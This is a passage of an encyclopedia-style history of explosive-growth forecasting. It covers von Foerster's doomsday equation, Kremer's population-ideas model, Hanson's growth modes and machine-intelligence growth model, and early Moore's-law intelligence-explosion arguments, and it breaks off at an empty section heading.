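# From growth modes and hyperbolic growth to AI takeoff and explosive-growth forecasts, 1990s–2026

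## Hyperbolic growth and the feedback between people and ideas

Explosive-growth forecasts are predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does today. The reasoning behind them predates the technology. By 1960 scholars had noticed that the human population had been growing at a rising percentage rate for thousands of years, and economists later found much the same pattern in estimates of world output. Growth that had sped up before might do so again, and from the 1990s a few economists and futurists suggested that machine intelligence could be the cause. Their ideas were taken up in the debate over AI takeoff (the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects) and in attempts to forecast world output over the coming century.

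A quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it increases in a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, GWP was $74 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices, and had doubled since 2000. That doubling took 19 years, which is growth of about 3.7% a year, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

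### Exponential and hyperbolic curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way. The amount added each year increases, which fits the common use of "exponential" to mean "faster and faster", but the percentage rate does not. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity gets bigger.

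Suppose a population of 100 million takes 1,000 years to double. Under exponential growth, every later doubling also takes 1,000 years, while under the hyperbolic growth shown in the table below, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Population | Year reached, exponential | Length of doubling, hyperbolic | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | – | 0 |
| 200 million | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1,000 |
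| 400 million | 2,000 | 500 years | 1,500 |
| 800 million | 3,000 | 250 years | 1,750 |
| 1.6 billion | 4,000 | 125 years | 1,875 |
| 3.2 billion | 5,000 | 62.5 years | 1,937.5 |
| 6.4 billion | 6,000 | 31.3 years | 1,968.8 |
| 12.8 billion | 7,000 | 15.6 years | 1,984.4 |

The last column never reaches the year 2,000, because the first doubling takes half of those 2,000 years and each later doubling takes half of the time that remains (1,000 + 500 + 250 + …). Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before that year. The date at which a growth formula reaches infinity is called its singularity. No real population can become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, and we can't tell from the mathematics whether growth will then level off or collapse.

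One equation covers both curves. Let y be the size of the population or economy, and let its growth rate be s·y^B, where s is a constant and B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly size affects the rate. The absolute increase per year is the growth rate times y:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

With B = 0 the size drops out of the growth rate and growth is exponential. With B = 1, as in the table, doubling the size doubles the rate. To solve the equation for positive B, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from a starting size y₀ at time zero:

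y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts out positive and falls by s·B every year until it reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, y grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. The starting growth rate is s·y₀^B, so the time to the singularity is 1/(B × the starting growth rate). The population in the table starts growing at 0.05% a year, so with B = 1 it reaches the singularity after 1/0.0005 = 2,000 years.

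This happens for any positive B, not just when B is 1. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total. When B is 0, every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the singularity arrives after about 3,400 years for a B of 0.5 and after about 15,000 for a B of 0.1.

### The doomsday equation

The University of Illinois physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, opened *Doomsday* (1960) by challenging the usual models of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, then level off. People can talk to one another, the three argued, and so can form a coalition against nature. A bigger coalition may well be more effective, in which case growth should speed up as numbers rise.

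They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until the singularity)^0.99

The power in this formula is 1/B, so B is about 1.01. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Von Foerster and his co-authors also calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have dated the singularity to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

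The decimal falls in the middle of November 2026. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The paper also had a serious purpose. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing it with von Foerster, who wanted people to do something about population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper's last pages propose a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold the average family to a little over two children.

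The predicted day came three weeks before this December. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026) puts world population at about 8.3 billion, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July. The formula had done rather well for three decades, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Its errors then grew quickly. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were a little over 6 billion people, and 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the true number. Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, although the paper ends by recommending smaller families.

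### Kremer's model

The doomsday paper's curve fit the data well, but the paper only sketched a reason for the fit. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) worked out an economic reason, based on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but every farmer in the world can use its design simultaneously, and inventing the design costs the same whether ten people copy it or ten million. Economists call such goods nonrival. If each person has some small chance of having a useful idea, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

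The model has three parts. Output Y depends on technology A and population P, working a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is A·P^(α−1), which therefore falls as the population grows.

Next comes an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Above some income m, more children survive and the population grows; below it, the population shrinks. Numbers settle where income equals m, which gives

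P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, P rises with the cube of A, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

Finally, if each person produces ideas at a rate q, and each idea improves technology by a given percentage, then A grows at the rate q·P. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = [q/(1−α)]·P

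This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1, now with an economic meaning for every term.

The assumption most open to attack is that every idea adds a fixed percentage to technology, however advanced it already is. Kremer took a more general rule from the economist Charles Jones, in which new technology per year equals q·P·A^φ. Setting φ = 1 gives the simple model, while at lower values each percentage point of progress takes more inventors as technology advances. The scale exponent becomes B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ). With α at two-thirds and φ at zero, so that each idea adds a fixed absolute amount, B is two-thirds, and it does not reach zero until φ falls to −2. Growth will therefore still accelerate if ideas get a good deal harder to find, provided the number of people looking for them keeps rising.

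Kremer built on a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, who had already combined Malthus's theory with the idea that population drives invention. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup in thinking that hunger forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer objected that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history, whereas Boserup's account implies that richer people should have tried less hard to innovate. Lee's model also leads to a different outcome from Kremer's. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that Lee's equations yield double exponentials, curves whose logarithm grows exponentially. These curves accelerate forever but stay finite at every date. The singularity therefore depends on the exact form of the feedback, and accelerating growth in the historical record is not enough to establish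 one.

Kremer's fuller model also explains how the acceleration in population growth ends. People can only reproduce so fast, so as invention speeds up, births eventually fail to keep pace and income rises. Above a certain income, families have fewer children. This demographic transition lowers population growth through prosperity, without requiring famine. The world's population growth rate did peak, at 2.1% in 1968, and StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces United Nations projections, puts it at 0.83% for 2026.

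### The evidence from population

Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years, when there were about 125,000 tool-making hominins. Figures before 10,000 BC came from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from then to 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and later ones mostly from the United Nations. He then regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on the population at the start of the period. If the pace of technological progress were unrelated to population, the slope would be zero. Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires.

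He also estimated the exponent B from the data. Giving more weight to longer periods, he got 1.03 for the whole series and 1.22 for the series cut off at 1960, before the slowdown. Without the weights, he got 1.43 and 0.91. Kremer advised readers to treat all these estimates with caution, but they suggest that B for population was around 1 and well above zero.

Random errors in the old population figures probably do not explain the result. If a historian undercounts the population in one century, growth over the next century looks too fast, so such errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what Kremer found. The trend also appears before the industrial era. In his figures, growth averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. A systematic error shared by all the sources would be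 harder to rule out.

Kremer looked for an independent check in the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If people in each region began with similar technology and population density, the regions with more land had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans restored contact around 1500.

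| Region | Land (million km²) | People c. 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer put the probability of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120.

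Five cases are not many, though, and more land has advantages besides more inventors, such as more wild plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also predicts the order of the population densities better than their sizes. When Kremer tuned it to match the density of the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated density. Even that required a feedback roughly six times stronger than the one in his regressions. He blamed this partly on poor estimates for 10,000 BC and partly on the model's crude assumptions. The comparison is good evidence that being small and isolated holds back a population's technology, but it gives little support to any particular value of B.

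### From people to output

Mathematically, the feedback does not have to run through births. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools on twice as much land can produce twice as much. If they also have better ideas, they produce more than twice as much, which economists call increasing returns. Growth depends on which of these inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can increase their stock by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable and land is not. Population was accumulable while extra food meant extra people.

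In Roodman's illustrative economy, machines, workers and skills each have an exponent of 0.3 in production, technology has an exponent of 1, and land, which is fixed, has the remaining 0.1. If each accumulable input receives a constant share of output and nothing wears out, the inputs grow in step, and output is proportional to x^1.9, where x is their common size. This gives dx/dt = s·x^1.9, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.9. In general, B is the sum of the accumulable inputs' exponents minus 1.

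Technology contributes less when research gets harder. If the yield of research varies with A^φ, as in Charles Jones's rule, technology grows only as x^(1/(1−φ)). Roodman recalculated φ from American data on falling research productivity and got about −3, so technology contributes 0.25 instead of 1. Adding the 0.9 for machines, workers and skills gives 1.15, so growth still accelerates, though weakly. If higher output no longer leads families to have more children, workers drop out of the sum, the total falls to 0.85, and growth slows as the economy expands. The parameters are only illustrative, but much of the later argument about AI is about whether machines could replace the workers' contribution to this sum.

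Testing such a model requires estimates of past output as well as population, but nobody measured output before modern times. The standard starting point is De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, which multiplies Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. For the years after 1820, De Long used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier years, he noted that between 1820 and the Second World War population growth had risen by one percentage point for every $1,165 increase in income per person, in 1990 prices. He assumed that this relation had always held and inferred earlier incomes from population growth. This gives $344 a year per person in 10,000 BC and $722 in 1800.

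The incomes before 1820 are thus inferred from population figures. A plague that cut population growth would appear as a fall in income, even if the survivors ate better than before. De Long also adjusted for new goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and credited the modern world with an extra fourfold gain in income, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. This lowers the figures up to 1800 roughly fourfold relative to today's, to $93 for 10,000 BC and $195 for 1800. He also published a series without this adjustment.

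The adjustment for new goods has a large effect on the oldest estimates. For 10,000 BC, De Long's preferred estimate of GWP is $0.37 billion with the adjustment and $1.38 billion without it. Roodman uses $1.6 billion, based on $400 per person, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. All three estimates assume a population of 4 million.

That headcount is uncertain. McEvedy and Jones could draw on Roman and Chinese censuses for dates after about 200 BC, but relied on archaeology and anthropology for earlier ones. They wrote of their method, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Their atlas puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while Deevey estimated 86.5 million. De Long found that most long-run population series were close to one another, but warned that this didn't show they were right. Later work often reuses these series. For example, *Was an Industrial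 Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) takes its population levels from Kremer with two small changes.

In De Long's preferred series, GWP grew about 470-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, while population grew 225-fold and income per person only about twofold. An exponent fitted to GWP before the industrial era therefore mostly reflects population estimates.

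## Hanson's 1998 model of history as a series of growth modes

Von Foerster and Kremer each described the human past with a single hyperbolic curve. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which went out on 5 June to the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of life extension, nanotechnology and artificial minds, instead described the world economy as growing through a sequence of exponential modes. The present mode had lasted about a century, with output doubling every 15 years. If history was a guide, the economy might move within 50 years or so to a faster mode, with a doubling time of between one month and four years.

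In 1998, Robin Hanson was a health-policy scholar at Berkeley. He later became an economist at George Mason University. He defined a growth mode as a long period in which the economy grows exponentially at one characteristic rate. In his model, the acceleration in the historical record comes from a handful of changes between modes, and the thousands of other upheavals either made little difference or were due to happen at about that time anyway. Historians had long described a similar progression from foraging to farming to industry, but Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted it to data. Roodman credits him as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

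### Fitting the modes to two million years of output

Hanson revised *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) several times, and the web version of 3 May 2000 has full tables. It uses 54 estimates of world output, mostly from De Long's preferred series. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced Deevey's old figures with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The estimated growth rate of the hunting era therefore rests largely on those two numbers and the figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

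Hanson's first attempt adds four exponentials. Each mode is present from the beginning and grows at its own constant rate, but a fast mode that starts tiny takes a long time to matter. Once it overtakes the slower modes, it sets the growth rate of the total. He chose the sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The best fit had doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

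The 58-year mode, which dominated from 1730 to 1903, was hard to match with anything in history. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum switches between modes too quickly to follow the slow arrival of industry. Hanson therefore combined three modes with a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

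C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how abruptly one mode replaces the other. With a = 1 the formula is a plain sum. With a very large a, C is just the larger of x and y, so the economy jumps to the new growth rate the moment y overtakes x. As a approaches zero, the change becomes endlessly slow. Differentiating the logarithm of C shows why:

growth rate of C = w × (growth rate of y) + (1 − w) × (growth rate of x), where w = y^a/(x^a + y^a)

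The weight w is one-half when the two modes are equal in size. Hanson's fit gave a power a of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. At the farming value, the new mode gets 90% of the weight once it is two and a half times as large as the old one, while at the industry value it has to be about 14 billion times as large.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over previous mode | Output multiplied by | Power a |
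|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | about 480 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | about 190 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold | over 580 so far | 0.094 |

The speed-ups are ratios of doubling times. Hunting had no earlier economy, so Hanson compared its doubling time with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years in the fossil record. The fifth column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes would have produced alone. This version has as many adjustable numbers as the sum of four exponentials, but its average error is slightly smaller, at 1.7%.

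Farming's weight in the formula rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight makes the same rise in only about 425 years, but that is 67 of industry's doubling times, and the midpoint is 2020. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming.

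The programmer Hal Finney, a regular on the list, doubted the industrial figures in an earlier draft. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) asked whether farming could still outweigh industry, and whether industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years when even the American stock market had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson (2000), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that growth at the midpoint is only half its final rate, so a doubling time of about 15 years fits. He had no ready answer about farming. In the May text, he accepts that much of the non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode, which means the labels can't be taken literally. He tentatively suggests that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, because the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when world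 output took about a century to double.

### A next mode that doubles in two weeks

To forecast from this table, Hanson assumed that the speed-up in each new mode, and the amount of growth before the next transition, come from the same distributions as in earlier modes. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next speed-up is similar to one of the three in the table, the new doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

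The timing is much less precise. Under the CES formula, two complementary modes produce far more together than apart. When x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times either, or about 1,600 times with industry's power of 0.094. By this measure, in 1976 industry had already multiplied output by more than farming had, and in 1996 by more than hunting had, so both forecast dates had passed before Hanson published them. When he used the 16 doublings of animal brain size instead, the date moved to 2072. He also counted only the doublings of each mode's own term while it dominated, which gave 2067, 2075 or, using brain size, 2120.

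Hanson later described such a transition year by year in an essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) forwarded to the list. In his example, the world economy grows 6% in 2040, and the new mode arrives as gradually as industry did. The change in 2041 is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation, but growth then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People who waited for clear evidence would have at most a couple of years to prepare.

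In a reply to Finney, Hanson (1999) thought that, with only about four modes observed so far, it was presumptuous to project dozens more but probably safe to project one or two. Even a mode in which the economy doubled twenty times, once every two years, would last only 40 years, and he expected growth to meet physical limits within a few decades of that.

The forecast changed a good deal between versions. The September 1998 abstract, reproduced on Hanson's web page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, has the same range as the June message, one month to four years. Hanson posted a revision in March 2000 and wrote in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century, meaning an upheaval caused by extremely fast growth, not a formula reaching infinity. The predicted doubling time was now only weeks. The March draft had two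 hunting modes, with doubling times of 1.4 million and 130,000 years. Hanson announced new prehistoric population data in April, and by May one hunting mode was enough. The industrial figures hardly changed.

In the final version, of December 2000, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days. In the May text, he had written that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, quotes the later wording as "could see", with a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. In his 2004 essay, Hanson gave a doubling time of seven to sixteen days and put the change within about 70 years. He had by then added the expansion of the universe as the slowest mode, and the seven-day figure comes from the 300-fold difference in growth rate between that mode and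 animal brains.

Most of the fall from years to weeks comes from the choice of formula. In the May 2000 paper, the sum of four exponentials still gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The 4-year figure arises because the step from the 58-year mode to the 15-year mode was only fourfold. The CES formula has no 58-year mode, so every remaining speed-up is over a hundredfold. It also starts the forecast from an industrial doubling time less than half as long. Both formulas fit the past about equally well.

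### How far the past supports the forecast

Hanson checked his method by refitting both formulas with data only up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000; the actual figure was 37-fold. The CES formula, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060. Its estimate of the final doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the model predicted growth rates better than dates.

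The 35-fold result is impressive, but industry had been spreading for over a century by 1900, so the check shows that the formula can follow a mode already under way. The two-week forecast is about a mode that does not appear in the data. A closer parallel would be to predict industry from the modes before it. This gives roughly the right speed, since dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the earlier speed-ups of 152 and 246 gives 6.0 and 3.7 years, against the fitted 6.3. But the predicted date is about 1,200 years late. If farming had multiplied output as much as hunting did, industry would have become the larger part of the economy around AD 3200.

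Even the success with speed depends on a growth rate that the world has never had. At the twentieth century's doubling time of 15 years, industry grew 60 times faster than farming, well below the two earlier speed-ups. The formula also implies that growth should have kept rising after 2000, from about 5% a year towards almost 12%, but it averaged 3.7% a year until 2019. A critic made this point in the comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a LessWrong essay that favours distinct modes. The essay's author replied that industry reached different countries at different times, which blurs the transition and distorts a formula fitted to world totals. That would explain the odd midpoint of 2020, but it also makes the 6.3-year doubling time less trustworthy, and the two-week forecast starts from that figure.

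The errors of 1.7% and 10% are weaker evidence against the hyperbola than they appear, because each of Hanson's formulas has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. Hanson also had no explicit model of random errors. Output ran above or below his curves for centuries at a time, in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring data points are not independent evidence. Without a model of these errors, he could not calculate how often a smooth process would produce a history that looks like three modes, or put a margin of error around his two-week estimate. Later writers compared jumps with smooth acceleration more formally.

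The model also has a more basic limitation, which is that it draws on only three transitions. Only two of these compare one economy with another, and the other compares human output with the size of animal brains. Karnofsky considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern at all.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson looked for further evidence in prehistory. He argued that if farming arrived about as gradually as industry, growth should have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had instead placed a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. Hanson cited newer finds as support, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical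 of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit a single accelerating curve equally well and don't measure output.

### Machines that replace workers

The model also did not explain what causes a shift to a faster growth mode. Hanson suggested in the paper that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why farming and industry did not begin earlier, but not what the next mode would be or how fast it would grow. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (September 1998), Hanson called the historical trend the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, and added that a theoretical model would give him a lot more confidence.

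His own first theory had made him doubtful. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treated growth as a balance between the projects that technology makes worthwhile and people's willingness to save for them. People who expect to be richer later need a higher return to put off spending. On his standard assumptions, the return on the worst project that anyone undertakes is

return = (p − n)/(i − s)

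Here p is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, s is the share of capital used to make more capital, and i is the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. Total growth is s times the return. For 1995 Hanson used 3% for p, 1.4% for n, 50% for i and 34% for s, which gives a return of 10% and growth of 3.4%. As s approaches i, the denominator approaches zero and growth rises sharply. Hanson estimated that s had risen from 7% in 1750, and at that pace it would reach i around 2150.

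A new technology could bring that date forward only by making almost every kind of investment more productive at once. Improving one input does little if the others still limit production. Free electricity, for example, would barely change the economy at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it. Hanson thought it unlikely that any single technology could push the economy into very fast growth quickly.

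In the September message he suggested artificial minds as a candidate. He proposed that growth is limited by how fast the number of workers can increase, and that artificial minds would remove this limit. They could be AI programs or "uploads", which are computer simulations of particular human brains. He suggested putting the argument into a standard growth model, and three days later he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) that he had done so.

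The full paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from an ordinary production function:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K. Ordinary computers make workers more productive. The model's new feature is that L can include intelligent machines as well as people. While such a machine costs more than its work would earn, nobody builds one, and L grows only as fast as the population. Once computers become cheap enough, investors build machine workers for as long as they are as profitable as other computers. Labour can then be accumulated again, and factories can produce machine workers much faster than the human population can grow.

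If g is the growth rate of technology, n that of population and c the rate at which computers get cheaper, steady growth of output is

before: (g + α·n + γ·c) / (1 − β − γ)

after: (g + (α + γ)·c) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving 1% a year, population growing 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years, which makes c about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years. The second gives 45%, a doubling every 18 months. Growth is about ten times faster in the second formula because the numerator is five times larger, since labour expands with cheap computing instead of with births, and the denominator is half as large, since output can buy more of the inputs that produce it.

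In the same model, wages rise with output per person as long as machines only assist people. When machines can do the same work, competition ties wages to the cost of a machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a human needs to live on. People who own a share of the capital could still grow rich. In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. If the human advantage is three times larger in the 75th-percentile job than in the 25th, and output per person grows 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in only four years.

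Some jobs might stay human because customers value being served by a person. If such work keeps labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months, still about seven times as fast as before. Hanson called his estimates conservative, and his assumption of diminishing returns supports that. But he also ignored wear and tear and assumed investors could build machines instantly, and both choices raise his growth estimates.

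When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile it with his earlier doubts about any single technology. The essay contains a partial answer. Land and energy account for only a small share of world spending, so cheaper energy or new land in space would change little, but about 70% of world income pays for human labour. A machine that could do almost any job would therefore be broad enough to meet the earlier paper's main condition. That paper's other bottlenecks, such as raw materials and regulatory approval, would remain.

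In the machine-intelligence paper's main example, output doubles every 18 months, about 35 times more slowly than in the two-week forecast. Faster growth is possible if technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Hanson worked through one such case, with numbers chosen to again give a 16-year doubling time without intelligent machines. When machines took over enough work to lower human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubled every 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth rate, and growth accelerated continually. In that case, replacing workers brings back the kind of feedback between output and ideas that Kremer had used to explain the single curve, rather than starting a new exponential mode.

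## Runaway machine research and the dispute over local takeoff, 1996–2014

Hanson's machine-intelligence model described a whole economy, with wages, savings and ordinary machines. Other people on the Extropians list derived faster-than-exponential growth from a simpler argument that involved only computers and their designers. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. If computers took over the design work, each gain in their speed would also make the design work faster.

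The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the version of this idea based on Moore's law to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

### Computers that design faster computers

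In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, argued on the list that computer power would reach infinity four years after machines matched human researchers. He reasoned that computer power doubles every two years, and that once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the one before. In *Sites*, a message of 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity". The blogger Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the series of doublings from that essay, along with a predicted date of 2021.

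| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since machines matched people | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 times |
| 5th | 6½ weeks | 3.875 | 32 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 3.999996 | about a million times |

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of 1, as in Kremer's simple model, but with computing speed in place of population. The researchers in the table get new hardware only after each doubling. If they got every small gain immediately, the singularity would come after 2.9 years instead of four.

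Hanson had already replied to the argument on 17 November, objecting that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed reason to think computer power would double every two subjective years. The second objection is more damaging because Moore's law also depended on factories and growing research budgets, which faster thinking does not automatically supply.

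Yudkowsky later conceded part of this. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he considered what would happen if Intel's engineers suddenly had 2018-standard computers. He expected little change, perhaps a doubling every 17 months instead of 18, because a lack of computing power was not holding them back. The series works only if machines replace the engineers, much as the economy in Hanson's model took off only when machines began to replace workers instead of assisting them.

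The roboticist Hans Moravec put the idea into equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor:

V = e^W

The growth rate of V is then simply the pace at which knowledge accumulates, dW/dt. Moravec chose units in which human researchers working alone add knowledge at a rate of 1. Speed grows exponentially, which is the ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a pace proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. The growth rate of V equals V itself, so B is 1 and the solution, V = −1/t, reaches infinity at time zero. Moravec thought it most realistic for both to contribute:

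dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

While V is small, this curve looks like exponential growth. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, the singularity is 13 years away when machines contribute 1% as much as people do, and two years away when they contribute equally.

Moravec called the starting assumption "surely too optimistic". He had pictured independent advances, such as a better sorting algorithm and a better circuit, each doubling the benefit of the other, but new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. With V = W, growth was only exponential, but V = W² again produced a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) reached the general rule that any B above zero produces a singularity. He also found a borderline equation, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose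 solution is a double exponential with no singularity, like the curves from Lee's population model.

Hal Finney had posted similar equations and doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. Replying to Finney in November 1999, Hanson objected that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of growth economics. Anyone can write down equations with singularities, but he thought only those that already explained past growth were worth extending to computers. His test was whether the exponents of all the inputs that can be accumulated add up to more than one. Moravec's equations include only knowledge and computers, so they can't show whether the total exceeds one.

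Ord adds that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of research in a finite time, so the length of a round must shrink towards zero. This condition is easy to miss in smooth equations. If a new generation of chips always took at least three months to design and build, the first four rows of the table would be unchanged, but after that speed would double every three months. Growth would then be exponential, and even without a singularity it would still be 16-fold a year.

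### A whole economy or one project

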